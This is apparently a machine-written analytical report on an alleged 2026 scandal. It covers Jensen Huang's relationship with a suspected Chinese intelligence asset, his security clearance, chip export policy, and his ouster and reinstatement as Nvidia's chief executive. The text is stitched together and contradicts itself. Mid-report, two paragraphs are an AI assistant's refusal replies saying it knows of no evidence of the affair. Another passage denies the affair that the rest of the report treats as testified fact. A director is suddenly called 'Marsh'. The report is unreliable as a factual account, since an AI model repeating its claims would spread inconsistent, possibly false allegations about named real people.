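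The word "sensitive" is also ambiguous. Huang acknowledged that his phone and personal computer held nonpublic information about Nvidia's business, which could mean anything from details of an upcoming chip to travel plans.

### From an unattended phone to the MSS

The argument that China obtained secrets from these devices has four steps:

1. Alice Huang had access to the devices.
2. The devices held something valuable.
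3. She, or someone she let in, copied it.
4. The copy reached the MSS.

Huang's testimony supports the first step if "access" means an opportunity. It also makes the second likely, since most chief executives' phones contain something a competitor would want. His may have held less than most, because he testified that he routinely deletes messages. That habit would have limited what a thief could read, and it also leaves investigators with less evidence.

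No public evidence supports the third step. A locked modern phone encrypts its contents, so an intruder would need the passcode or specialised equipment. Someone close to the owner might watch him type the code, and intelligence services have such equipment, but these facts show only that copying was possible. The Jerusalem Post notes that the testimony does not establish that she handled the devices, unlocked them or saw anything on them.

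Huang has handed his devices to Nvidia, and senators want a forensic examination, according to the Associated Press. Examiners might find spyware, a suspicious connection or a record that someone unlocked the phone at an odd hour, but they could not tell whether someone had photographed the screen. If Huang has replaced his phone since 2024, they might not have the right one. An outside examiner would be better than Nvidia, which would benefit from a clean result.

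There is more support for the claim that Alice Huang passed information to Beijing than for the claim that it came from Jensen Huang's phone. US officials told the New York Times that she had passed information to Beijing, but it could have been about Megaspeed's own orders, gossip from a trade fair, or something Jensen Huang told her over dinner.

The Wall Street Journal reported that officials did not believe she had passed on "intelligence of significance", which is evidence against a serious loss. The strength of that evidence depends on what the agencies could see. They had kept her under electronic surveillance for at least a year, according to the November press reports. A year before November 2026 is only late 2025, so they may not have been monitoring her at the time of the Shanghai trip. Intercepts would also miss a copy that someone carried by hand.

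Huang could have given away secrets in conversation without losing control of any device. He told senators that he did not believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information, and that she had not asked him to disclose his conversations with the president. Both statements may be true, but the first depends on his judgement of what was sensitive. A remark that a product is running late, or that a customer is angry about its allocation, may seem trivial to a chief executive but be useful to an analyst who can combine it with many others. He had no reason to be guarded with her if, as he told the House, it "never crossed my mind" that she might be a spy.

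On 8 November, more than three weeks before Huang told lawmakers about Shanghai, Nvidia's board said it had "no reason to believe" anyone had compromised the company's secrets or national security. The statement is compatible with his testimony, because an opportunity to steal secrets is not enough reason to believe that anyone stole them. The opportunity does justify investigating, and the board's investigators can now ask about a specific trip and specific devices.

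### The security clearance

A security clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information, but they can see a particular piece only if they need it for their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Huang held clearance allowing him access to US nuclear secrets until 2026* summarises a CNN report that Huang received a "Q" clearance in 2019 through Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has worked with Nvidia on supercomputers for a decade. Q is the Energy Department's high-level clearance and covers highly classified nuclear information. Headlines about "access to nuclear secrets" are therefore accurate about his eligibility, but they don't establish which secrets, if any, he saw.

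Huang seemed to know little about his security clearance. Asked in the House interview which clearance he held, he said "I'm not certain, sir", Stanciuc reports. He did not know which agency had granted it and could not recall a briefing on its obligations. He was also unfamiliar with the term TS/SCI, which refers to top secret information with extra restrictions, often because it comes from intelligence sources. Not knowing the term is forgivable, since the Energy Department has its own labels, but his failure to recall a briefing is harder to excuse.

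Huang had a better excuse for not knowing whether his clearance was still active, because people in government apparently disagreed about it. On 25 November, CBS News reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still has security clearance, sources say* (2026) that he had kept it. On 4 December, CBS News reported in *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026) that it had ended when he resigned and that nobody had restored it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department issued the clearance, confirmed the same day that it had ended and said Huang was "quite unlikely" to get a new one, according to Inquisitr's *Wright says Jensen Huang 'quite unlikely' to get clearance back* (2026).

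#### Whether he had to report the relationship

The government asks clearance applicants about "close and/or continuing contact" with foreign nationals, and it examines contacts from countries such as China more closely. It also encourages applicants to report anything someone could use to blackmail them. As with Nvidia's disclosure rule, officials can limit the risk only if they know about the relationship.

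Huang told the House that he believed he had held a clearance during the affair, and that he did not recall telling the government about Alice Huang. Two days later, Senator Catherine Cortez Masto asked whether he had ever reported the relationship. He first said he did not recall filling out clearance forms, then said that he had not needed to "disclose Alice in the form" and that this was his attorneys' advice, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Huang Says He Had Security Clearance But Did Not Report His Affair* (2026).

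The timing of the attorneys' advice matters. If they gave it before he signed a form, he had thought about the relationship carefully enough to ask a lawyer, which makes it less likely that he forgot the form. If they gave it while preparing him for Congress, it may be a sound legal defence, but it cannot explain why he stayed silent at the time.

The advice could still be correct. A Q clearance typically lasts five years, so Huang would have had to renew his in 2024. If he completed the form early that year, he and Alice Huang had, by his account, only sporadic contact and no romantic relationship at the time. An occasional business acquaintance might not have counted as a close or continuing contact.

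However, the duty to report continues after the form is filed. A government-wide directive in force since 2017 requires clearance holders to report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection or intimacy. A relationship that began in late 2024 and lasted more than a year would seem to qualify. CNN reported that the government would have examined Huang's clearance again in March 2026, when Trump appointed him to his science and technology council. Officials had already told the president about the affair by then, according to ABC News, so Huang's silence does not fully explain why he kept the clearance until November.

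### The warning Huang says he never received

In a defensive briefing, counterintelligence officers warn a person they believe a foreign service is targeting. In the US, the FBI usually does this. Agents meet the person privately and decide how much to reveal. They may describe the foreign service's usual methods, or name a particular contact and explain why that contact worries them. The person can then end the contact, change passwords and tell the agents what has already happened, so a good briefing protects the target and gives investigators a witness.

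The FBI gave Representative Eric Swalwell, a California Democrat, a warning of this kind about a suspected Chinese intelligence operative in about 2015, and he cut off contact with her. Axios reported in December 2020 that she had raised money for his 2014 campaign and helped place an intern in his office. Officials did not accuse him of wrongdoing, and the House Ethics Committee closed its inquiry in 2023 without taking action.

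Huang says he had no such chance. He told the House that nobody had given him a defensive briefing, and the Select Committee on the CCP put this first among its excerpts. Published accounts describe officials warning Trump about Alice Huang, but not anyone warning Jensen Huang. If he had been briefed when Trump first heard, in autumn 2025, he could have ended the relationship several months sooner, though that would still have been too late for Shanghai.

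Officials might have had good reasons to keep quiet. A warned target may confront the suspect or start behaving differently, and a suspect who notices will stop using the phone that agents are monitoring. Jensen Huang also headed a company whose sales to Megaspeed were part of an export investigation. Agents who were unsure whether he was a victim, a witness or a possible subject would hesitate to show him their evidence.

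The FBI has withheld a briefing for this kind of reason before. In 2016, it suspected that people connected to Trump's presidential campaign might be coordinating with Russia, and it decided not to warn the campaign. The bureau's counterintelligence chief later explained that a warning might have led anyone involved to change tactics or cover their tracks, according to a 2019 report by the Justice Department's inspector general.

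Other explanations are less flattering. The intelligence may have been too thin to justify telling a famous executive that his lover was a suspected asset. Some officials were still calling her ties "circumstantial" in November 2026. Or officials may have thought the decision was no longer theirs after they told the president and he reportedly chose to do nothing.

The lack of a warning also does not excuse everything that followed. After the New York Times wrote about Jensen Huang, Alice Huang and the Megaspeed investigation in October 2025, he did not need a classified briefing to see that the relationship had become risky. By his own account, it lasted into 2026.

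The government also seems to have skipped the counterintelligence debriefing that would normally follow an exposure. In a debriefing, officers go through what a target said, what he carried and who could have accessed it, to estimate the damage. Jensen Huang testified on 1 December that he had never had one about Alice Huang, according to NPR. In late November, Attorney General Todd Blanche had declined to say whether federal investigators had interviewed Jensen Huang. But Huang told lawmakers that Vice President JD Vance had already offered to assure Nvidia's board that Huang's return would pose no national security risk, and that he did not know what that assessment was based on.

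## Did the relationship affect US chip policy?

No reliable evidence known to this report establishes that Jensen Huang and Alice Huang had an affair, or that any relationship between them affected US chip policy or the Megaspeed investigation. Nvidia had a commercial reason to seek looser export rules, since billions of dollars in sales to China were at stake.

The argument that Alice Huang influenced US chip policy depends on five claims: China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) wanted looser export controls, it asked her to press for them, she did so, Jensen Huang lobbied Washington because of her, and his lobbying changed policy. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would have about a 17% chance of being true. It is easy to believe that China wanted the chips and that Jensen Huang swayed Trump, but almost no public evidence supports the three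 claims about Alice Huang.

### What China wanted

According to an intelligence memo that circulated in the Trump administration in spring 2026, the MSS wanted Nvidia's most advanced processors. This is plausible, because Alibaba committed billions of dollars to renting such chips abroad through Megaspeed, which it would hardly have done if Chinese chips were as good.

According to TechSpot, Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, has replied that Beijing itself limits imports of the company's products. Events in 2025 support his claim. Weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume that July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told Chinese technology companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia had designed for them.

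But both of those chips were weakened versions. Rizzo's reply is therefore a good objection to the idea that the MSS wanted every control loosened, but it does little to rule out that the MSS wanted Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line. Washington never allowed Blackwell chips to be sold to China, however, which weakens the argument that the MSS influenced policy.

### What Alice Huang asked for

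The memo is the only public basis for the claim that the MSS wanted Alice Huang to influence Nvidia's chief executive, and it reportedly called this only a possible aim. Some coverage went further. A TechSpot subheading says she reportedly "pushed Nvidia to sell its best processors in China", but the article describes what the MSS allegedly recruited her to do and gives no instance of her doing it.

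Jensen Huang has denied under oath that the relationship affected US chip policy. He told House lawmakers that Alice Huang had never lobbied him to oppose tighter export controls, or to press the president to allow sales of the H200 or Blackwell chips, according to NPR. He also said he had never asked her or her husband to introduce him to Chinese officials or to help with regulators in China.

He had an obvious reason to deny it. But lying would have been risky, because the US agencies watching Alice Huang might have recorded the conversation, and he could not know what they had. His denial is therefore more credible than an ordinary denial from someone in trouble, though the surveillance may have started too late to catch their early meetings.

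Even if the denial is true, she could have influenced him without asking for anything. Suppose she told him that her Chinese customers were desperate for Blackwell chips and would switch to Huawei within a year if they could not get them. Any customer might share that sort of market gossip, but it would also be an argument for looser controls, and one he was already inclined to believe. Rizzo's statement that customers do not ask Nvidia to press Washington on China does not rule this out either.

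### Huang's case for selling to China

Jensen Huang testified that he and Alice Huang were in "sporadic" communication from late 2023, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. By then he had been publicly arguing against the export controls for months. In May 2023 he told the Financial Times that the controls had tied Nvidia's hands, and that Chinese companies would build their own chips if they could not buy American ones. That July he went to Washington with the heads of Intel and Qualcomm to argue against further limits. Nvidia had also designed slower versions of its best chips for China soon after the first controls in October 2022.

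His argument hardly changed after they met. In May 2025, after the Trump administration halted H20 exports, he told investors that US policy should not "drive half of the world's AI talent to rivals". Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected the new rule to cost it $10.5 billion in revenue in half a year. That November he warned that the US would "lose" the AI race if it stopped Nvidia from selling more of its advanced chips to China, according to *Big Tech CEOs should leave policy to the politicians*, an opinion piece in The Blaze that presents the argument as outrageous.

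Jensen Huang said the relationship ended in early 2026, but in October he still told Fortune that the opportunity in China was "large and growing". Open Magazine's *Jensen Huang's China push under scrutiny* (2026) revisited that interview after the scandal broke and found no established evidence that the relationship had influenced his position.

Jensen Huang lobbied more during the relationship. Transformer's *Not everyone’s happy about Jensen Huang’s direct line to Trump* describes a drastic increase in Nvidia's spending on lobbyists, and an even more valuable personal relationship between Huang and Trump. Most of this dates from 2025, when Huang was also seeing Alice Huang. But Trump took office that year and a single rule threatened $10.5 billion of Nvidia's sales, so the company could be expected to lobby harder anyway.

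He told the House that he was not familiar with the military uses of Nvidia's technology and would defer to the government on them. That fits badly with his years of telling the government that its controls were a mistake. The two positions are not contradictory, because his public case was mostly about markets and competition, but by his own account he knew little about the risk the controls were meant to address.

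### What he would have asked for anyway

Jensen Huang asked Washington to allow exports of the H20, the H200 and as much of the Blackwell line as he could get, but this is almost no evidence that Alice Huang influenced him. If he had never met her, he would still run the same company and face the same losses, so he would surely have made the same requests.

Evidence of influence would have to be something the imaginary Huang would not have done. For example, the real one might have:

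- asked for a change that helped Megaspeed but did little for Nvidia, such as an exemption for a particular data centre in Malaysia
- given up something Nvidia wanted in exchange for something only Beijing wanted
- changed his position soon after seeing her, with no business reason to do so
- told officials something in private that he was unwilling to argue in public.

Nobody has published an example of any of these that concerns the export rules. Nvidia did campaign against the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to Malaysia, where Megaspeed operated. But the rule would also have limited sales to most other countries, so Nvidia had plenty of reason to fight it anyway.

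Nvidia had a commercial reason to oppose the export controls, which limited its sales in China. Huang argued publicly that they cost American companies revenue and encouraged Chinese competitors to develop their own chips.

The best candidate for an effect on policy is in the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed. In the summer of 2025, after Singapore's police had questioned Alice Huang and taken her passport, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees export controls. Teter asked whether Kessler's agency had been involved in her detention, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that the agency's staff then faced restrictions on investigating Megaspeed and had to send any requests to Nvidia through Kessler.

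Jensen Huang says she contacted him and he then spoke to Teter, so the relationship may well have prompted the call. Without the relationship, he might still have wanted to know why police were holding the head of a large customer, but he would have been less likely to hear from her directly, and the US government says Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed that June.

What happened after the call is less clear. Kessler reportedly told the agents to handle the case by the book. Sending requests through one senior official can be an ordinary precaution when a company's lawyers are contacting agents directly. But if Bloomberg is right and the call caused the restrictions, the relationship affected a federal investigation, even though it didn't change the rules.

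### How the H200 decision was made

Huang had already helped to reverse one Trump decision before the H200 decision. Trump tightened the chip controls in 2025 and then "walked that move back" after meeting Huang, according to The Bulwark's *Donald, the Call Is Coming From Inside the House*. In August the government took a 15% share of H20 sales to China as part of the arrangement. The conservative commentator Ben Shapiro said the deal "sounds very cronyistic to me", in a broadcast quoted in Media Matters' *Ben Shapiro says the Trump administration's deal with Nvidia “sounds very cronyistic”*. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that Huang had worked on the deal behind the scenes for months in Washington and Beijing.

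Huang then wanted permission to sell better chips. In early November 2025, Trump told 60 Minutes that he would let Nvidia "deal with China", but not with its most advanced products. The Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials had talked him out of offering Blackwell to China's leader, Xi Jinping. The H200 was a compromise, one generation older than Blackwell but far more powerful than the H20. Huang discussed export controls with Trump at the White House on 3 December, and five days later Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

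Others besides Huang argued for more sales. According to *The True Scandal of the Nvidia Saga* (Lincicome, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick intervened to help Nvidia export advanced chips, against the views of other officials. Transformer also counts David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, among Huang's allies in the administration. Democrats and Republican China hawks denounced the decision. It looked worse because Justice Department prosecutors happened to announce on the same day that they had exposed a US operation smuggling Nvidia's AI chips, including H200s, to China (The Wire China, 2026).

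The January 2026 rule set the technical terms, including case-by-case review, a volume cap and laboratory tests in the United States. The 25% payment needed a separate mechanism because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so the government put a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China. The Treasury collects $25 million when a $100 million shipment arrives.

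Sales have been small. Lincicome, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, compared import duties with re-exports and estimated that the government had collected at most $333 million by the end of September 2026. At a 25% rate, that would mean about $1.3 billion worth of chips. Nvidia said in November that it had sold $2.4 billion worth and had stopped shipping. The difference may come from shipments after September, or from companies declaring a lower value at customs than the final sale price. Even $2.4 billion is less than a quarter of what Nvidia had expected to lose from the H20 rule over six months.

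Jensen Huang's lobbying probably helped change policy, since Trump moved towards his position twice after meeting him. But Trump had his own reasons, including trade negotiations with China and a revenue share that he described as his own idea. Huang also failed to get his way on Blackwell, the only product line that clearly fits the memo's description.

### What Trump knew

Officials briefed Trump on the relationship in autumn 2025, about a year before the espionage allegation became public, and he reportedly chose not to act. When he approved the H200 sales on 8 December, he therefore probably already knew that some of his own officials suspected Alice Huang of working for China.

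Huang got more access over the following year. Trump put him on the science and technology council in March 2026, and Rubio raised the relationship with Trump again in May. In June Huang said that the president "calls me in the middle of the night" (Boak 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*). *The CEO and the Spy* (Higdon 2026) reports that the administration also let him take part in talks with China. On 8 October Trump presented him with the National Medal of Science (Reuters photograph in Cillizza 2026, *Jensen Huang Is Back. Trump Got What He Wanted*). The New York Times made the espionage allegation public on 29 October, and Trump later said that the FBI was investigating.

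Weak intelligence or a wish not to alert Alice Huang could explain why Trump left things as they were and why nobody warned Jensen Huang. But neither explains why Jensen Huang received a seat on a presidential council or a role in talks with the country whose spies were supposedly targeting him.

The briefing also complicates the influence argument, because covert influence works best when the decision-maker does not know about it. If Trump had heard that Jensen Huang might be under Chinese influence, he could have discounted Huang's advice on China or asked someone else to check it. Nobody has said publicly whether he did either. If he ignored the warning, the H200 decision owes more to his own judgement and less to any influence from Alice Huang.

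### The ballroom gift and the deleted messages

Nvidia gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. When reporters asked Huang about it in October 2025, he said he was "incredibly proud and delighted to help contribute in a small way", according to Quartz. In the House interview, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, pointed out that the H200 decision came a month after the donation. Huang testified that the two were unrelated, NPR reports.

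The timing is weak evidence of a deal. Nvidia had wanted to sell better chips to China for years, so a gift in almost any month of 2025 would have come shortly before some decision it cared about. Google, Microsoft and many other companies also gave money to the ballroom. Federal bribery law requires prosecutors to prove that an official agreed to do something in return for a benefit, and nobody has published evidence of such an agreement here.

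Nvidia could still have benefited from the gift. It was about a quarter of 1% of the $10.5 billion the company had expected to lose, so it was an easy gesture of goodwill and would have been a very good bargain if it bought anything. A donor can also benefit without any agreement. If the president takes its chief executive's calls more readily afterwards, the company has gained an advantage over rivals that gave nothing.

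I don't know of any reliable evidence that Jensen Huang had this affair or gave testimony about it, though it may have happened after my training data ends. If you share the hearing transcript or news reports, I can write the paragraph from them. I could also write about Nvidia's documented lobbying on chip export controls.

In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, had helped Chinese companies get around US chip export controls. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips were diverted.

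### Is this a security scandal or a corruption scandal?

I don't know of any credible evidence that Jensen Huang had an affair with someone named Alice Huang, or that such a relationship involved espionage or affected US chip policy, so I can't write this section as fact. If you have reliable sources, I can write a paragraph based on what they establish. I could also write about Nvidia's documented lobbying on chip export controls.

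Rostoum (2026), in *The Nvidia Scandal Exposes American Blind Spots*, takes the security view, arguing that the affair highlights gaps in American efforts to keep advanced technology from China. This view is attractive because the harm does not depend on anyone's motives. If Alibaba trained AI models on tens of thousands of Blackwell chips in Malaysia, China gained that computing power whether Alice Huang was a spy, a businesswoman or both. An article in Foreign Affairs, quoted in Political Wire's *The Real Nvidia Scandal* (2026), blames the policy itself, calling it "riddled with loopholes" and "divorced from clear strategy".

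*Nvidia*, an article on the dispute for The Week, quotes Kelsey Atherton of the Center for International Policy, a progressive foreign policy group, as writing that the affair may "read like a spy thriller" but is "fundamentally a corruption problem" (Schwartz, 2026). That problem would remain without Alice Huang, since Nvidia would still have paid for part of the ballroom and Jensen Huang would still have had access to the president.

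The financial interests would remain too. Trump "loaded up on Nvidia stock" a week before his administration loosened the H200 rules, Lincicome writes, and his stake may have exceeded $60 million by the end of August 2026. He also cites reports that Lutnick's family and former investment firm had invested heavily in Nvidia and in the South-East Asian data centres that used its chips. Lincicome adds that whether these facts are connected "remains to be seen". On 12 November the senior Democrats on two congressional committees opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

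Some critics blame the system more than the people in it. Aaronson (2026), in *The case of Nvidia and the growing risk of AI and corruption*, argues that export controls are themselves fuelling corruption. Lincicome argues that officials who judge whether a sale threatens national security should not also "collect a commission on it". Refusing a $1 billion H200 sale costs the Treasury $250 million, so even honest officials face pressure to approve it.

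Waldman (2026), president of the Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal legal institute, sees a danger that nobody will be able to find out what happened. *Nvidia Case Is a Test for Congress* describes a sex scandal, a spy scandal and a smuggling operation that have become a scandal of "presidential arrogance and impunity". Waldman cites a Justice Department opinion that private citizens who advised the president can claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications secret. He also writes that the administration has threatened to criminally investigate lawmakers who investigate public corruption. If he is right, it is too early to argue over the label, because Congress may never get the records that would decide it.

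Waldman's account of the alleged espionage is less reliable. He relies on a New York Times report that spy agencies were certain Alice Huang was working with Chinese intelligence, but on the day he published, officials told congressional staff that they still did not fully understand her role. His argument about oversight does not depend on her being a spy.

Jonah Goldberg of The Dispatch, a conservative publication critical of Trump, makes an argument that people on the right may find more persuasive. In the passage Schwartz quotes, he says that the "more important scandal here is not the sex". He objects that Nvidia's board took Huang back under political pressure from the president, and so "gelded itself" and exposed the company to shareholder lawsuits. His objection is about who runs a private company, and it would apply even if every chip decision had been sound. Huang's reinstatement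 may still affect future chip decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reinstated As Nvidia CEO at Behest of President Trump*, expects Nvidia to go back to selling as many chips to China as it can.

*Nvidia's in Bed With a Chinese Spy—and Trump's in Bed With Nvidia* (Noah, 2026) combines the two readings, claiming, "National security is for sale." On this view, corruption caused the security failure. The theory is coherent, but it needs evidence that someone paid for a decision. So far, the public has seen only payments and decisions close together in time.

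Defenders of the administration reject both labels. Trump said that bringing Huang back was the "best thing for the Company", and Vespa (2026), in *No Shock the NYTimes Was Too Stupid to See Why Jensen Huang's*, calls the reinstatement essential. The best defence of the chip policy starts with Huang's argument, which predates the affair and convinces people with no tie to Alice Huang. The administration has also acted in ways that would be unlikely if Nvidia had bought it. It kept Blackwell out of China, took a quarter of the revenue from the sales it did allow, and charged 17 people over chip smuggling. In November 2026 it also blacklisted Megaspeed and restricted offshore rental, which cost Nvidia potential business.

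This is a good argument against the cruder versions of the corruption story, but the blacklisting and the rental rule both came after the newspapers had published. For the year or so in which Trump knew and the public did not, rental remained mostly legal. The new rule may also show only that Lutnick's opponents inside the administration had finally prevailed. Such rules normally come from his Commerce Department, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed this one. Waldman writes that Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spent weeks letting it be known that they were appalled by Nvidia's treatment and blamed Lutnick.

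## Why Huang resigned and how he was reinstated

Nvidia gave no reason for Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026. The most likely reason is that reports of a relationship with an employee who reported to him had appeared late the night before. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after President Trump and senior officials lobbied the directors and assured them that he was not a security risk. The directors had begun their own investigation of him two weeks earlier and had not finished it.

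### What directors owe shareholders

Nvidia is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets its directors' duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, not for their own benefit or that of someone they feel beholden to.

Judges rarely ask whether a board's decision was wise. Under the "business judgment rule", a court presumes that directors were informed and acted in good faith, and lets their decision stand unless a shareholder can show otherwise. Without this rule, directors would avoid any risk that might lead to a lawsuit. A court would therefore examine how Nvidia's directors reached their decision and in whose interests they acted, rather than whether Huang is the best person to run the company.

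Directors rarely have to pay damages merely for acting in haste. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, liable for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting, with little idea of what the company was worth. Delaware soon let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. Shareholders who want damages from directors now usually have to prove disloyalty or bad faith, so lawsuits like those against Nvidia's board focus on the directors' independence.

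An independent director can decide a matter without letting a personal interest or relationship influence the decision. Stock exchange rules test for ties that are easy to check, such as recent employment at the company. Courts may also consider close friendships and shared investments. Harvey Jones, who became Nvidia's first chairman when Huang resigned, has been a director since 1993, the year Huang co-founded the company. His long service does not disqualify him, and it means he knows what Nvidia would lose without Huang, but a sceptical shareholder could cite it to question his independence.

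### The resignation and the refusal

The board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November and announced it the next day, according to the company filing described in Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Shareholder Sues Jensen Huang and Other Officers and Directors* (2026). Chan and Ortutay write that the reports about the employee came out that same Wednesday. The timing suggests that the reports prompted the resignation, but the directors may have known about the relationship before the press did, or Huang may have decided to leave on his own.

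The board found the second relationship harder to defend than the first. On 8 November the directors had expressed confidence in Marsh and presented him mainly as the possible target of a foreign intelligence service. That defence did not cover a relationship with a subordinate, which had nothing to do with China.

Huang gave up his board seat as well as his job. In its announcement, Nvidia thanked him for "immeasurable contributions" and said the board would look for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. Colette Kress became interim chief executive while remaining chief financial officer, a post she had held since 2013. Her appointment was a quick way to reassure customers, but the chief executive and chief financial officer must each certify the company's accounts, and she now held both posts.

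Jones had previously run Synopsys, which makes chip design software. A chairman who is not the CEO can set the board's agenda and call the directors together without the CEO, which is useful when they need to discuss the CEO's conduct.

On 17 November the board also created a committee to oversee national security and export controls. It has three directors, must meet at least quarterly and will work with independent experts, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia establishes committee to oversee national security after Jensen Huang's departure* (2026). Nvidia describes it as a standing committee, so it should outlast the scandal. It fills a gap, since Huang could later tell Congress little about export compliance.

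An online petition supporting Huang, called "Stand with Jensen", appeared the day after his resignation was announced. Current and former employees, investors and Silicon Valley figures signed it, including Elon Musk. The signatories asked the board to bring Huang back while the investigation continued, or until there was "compelling evidence" that his departure was in Nvidia's interest. This would have reversed a common practice, since companies often keep an executive away from work until investigators finish.

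On 17 November, Huang acknowledged "serious mistakes" in his personal life and wrote on social media that he would be "honored" to return if the board thought it best for the company. Jones said on Nvidia's earnings call that afternoon that the board had "unanimously accepted his resignation and does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO".

The word "unanimously" describes how the directors accepted the resignation, but Jones did not say how they had voted on Huang's offer, or whether they had voted on it at all. The phrase "does not intend" also left them room to change their minds, although few investors can have expected them to do so within six days.

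### How the White House changed the board's mind

Trump's support grew stronger over the following week. On 16 November, the day before the refusal, he had said that he "would not mind" seeing Huang reinstated. By Friday 20 November he wanted Huang to "make a big apology and go back", according to Mollman in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. Trump also said that he had discussed Huang with China's president, Xi Jinping, who had called him brilliant. Spies for Xi's government had allegedly targeted Huang. On Sunday Trump publicly urged the board to rehire Huang.

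The private campaign was more important. Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang and work with the directors, according to the New York Times passage in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said the White House thought Vance's earlier career in Silicon Valley would help him overcome the directors' reservations (Madhani and Rugaber, *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also helped persuade the board, as did Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had called for a "dramatic shake-up" at Nvidia a week earlier.

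Huang has said under oath that Vance offered to vouch for him to the board on national security, though Huang did not know on what basis. He therefore knew before his reinstatement that he had the government's support, but could not have told the directors why they should rely on it.

Trump also spoke to Huang that Sunday, and said Huang had promised to work harder than before. There may be little record of their conversations. Huang testified that he generally took Trump's calls in private and did not routinely keep messages (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). He could not recall whether he had deleted texts with Trump or Lutnick.

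Semafor reported that Trump had dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang. Trump declined to confirm it, telling CNBC, "Basically, I was represented at the board." But he was keen to take credit. Huamani and Madhani report him saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." His communications director said he had been "totally involved". The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* (2026), called the effort an "unprecedented campaign" to bend a board to a president's will.

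According to Madhani and Rugaber, Trump had several motives. He was relying on AI for economic growth and feared that falling technology shares would damage it. He thought a Chinese company might hire Huang. He also disliked seeing a founder lose his company over extramarital affairs, after newspapers had covered his own. None of these motives concerned whether Huang had followed Nvidia's rules, a large part of the board's investigation.

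On 23 November the directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as president, chief executive and a director. Nvidia announced that they had held several discussions with him and were satisfied with his candour. Jones remained chairman, and Kress went back to being only chief financial officer.

### What the government's assurances were worth

Officials gave the board separate assurances about crime and security. Neither implies the other, because a chief executive can be careless with secrets without breaking any law, and one who has committed tax fraud may not be a security risk.

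Trump said Attorney General Todd Blanche had told him that the government had no evidence of Huang breaking the law. The Journal reports that Trump, Vance and other officials spent 48 hours passing Blanche's assurances on to directors. A week later, an official in Blanche's department told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

The weight of Blanche's "no evidence" statement depends on how thoroughly investigators had looked. On 23 November the Justice Department still had an open criminal investigation into Megaspeed, Alice Huang's former company. Prosecutors can have good grounds for investigating a customer and no evidence against its supplier, so the statement may have been accurate, but it described an unfinished investigation. Two days after the reinstatement, House lawmakers had not yet questioned Huang, and Blanche would not say that month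 whether federal investigators had.

It was also an odd assurance for an attorney general to give, because prosecutors usually avoid clearing people during an investigation. Evidence may turn up later, and a defence lawyer will then quote the earlier statement. Investigators also knew that the president had staked his credibility on Huang.

The security assurance is harder to assess because nobody has explained it. Nvidia said only that input from "senior levels" of the government had made the board confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. It did not name the officials or describe their reasons. The New York Times reported that Trump pressed ahead despite concerns from his own national security agencies.

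Later statements make the assurance look premature. On 24 November, intelligence officials told congressional staff that they still did not fully understand Alice Huang's role. A week later, Jensen Huang testified that nobody had debriefed him about her. If his testimony is accurate, officials vouched for him without first asking him what he had told her or what she might have seen.

The best defence of the assurance is that it concerned the future. By late November the affair was over and public, so nobody could use it to blackmail Huang, and he had good reason to be wary of new acquaintances. Even if he had let secrets slip in 2024, he might pose little risk in 2026. US agencies had also watched Alice Huang for at least a year and may have seen enough to be reassured. This argument is reasonable, but it leaves open whether China had already obtained anything, so it supports a narrower claim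 than many investors probably heard.

Other officials were more concerned, including Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who did not expect Huang to get his security clearance back. The two positions can be reconciled, since the government resolves doubts about a clearance against the applicant, and running Nvidia does not require one. Still, the board had heard that there was no risk, not just that the risk was acceptable.

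Trump's argument is also hard to reconcile with the assurance. He told CNBC that Huang's case was different because of the "vast amount of knowledge in his brain", and worried that a Chinese company might recruit him. Someone who might take that knowledge to China is a security risk of some kind, though keeping him at Nvidia would be one way to reduce that risk.

### Was the board right to take him back?

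Directors should act in the interests of shareholders, many of whom wanted Huang back. Thousands of employees did too, according to The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia*. Nvidia's shares fell sharply after he left and jumped when he returned. If the board had ignored all this for the sake of procedure and engineers had started to leave, it would have served its investors badly.

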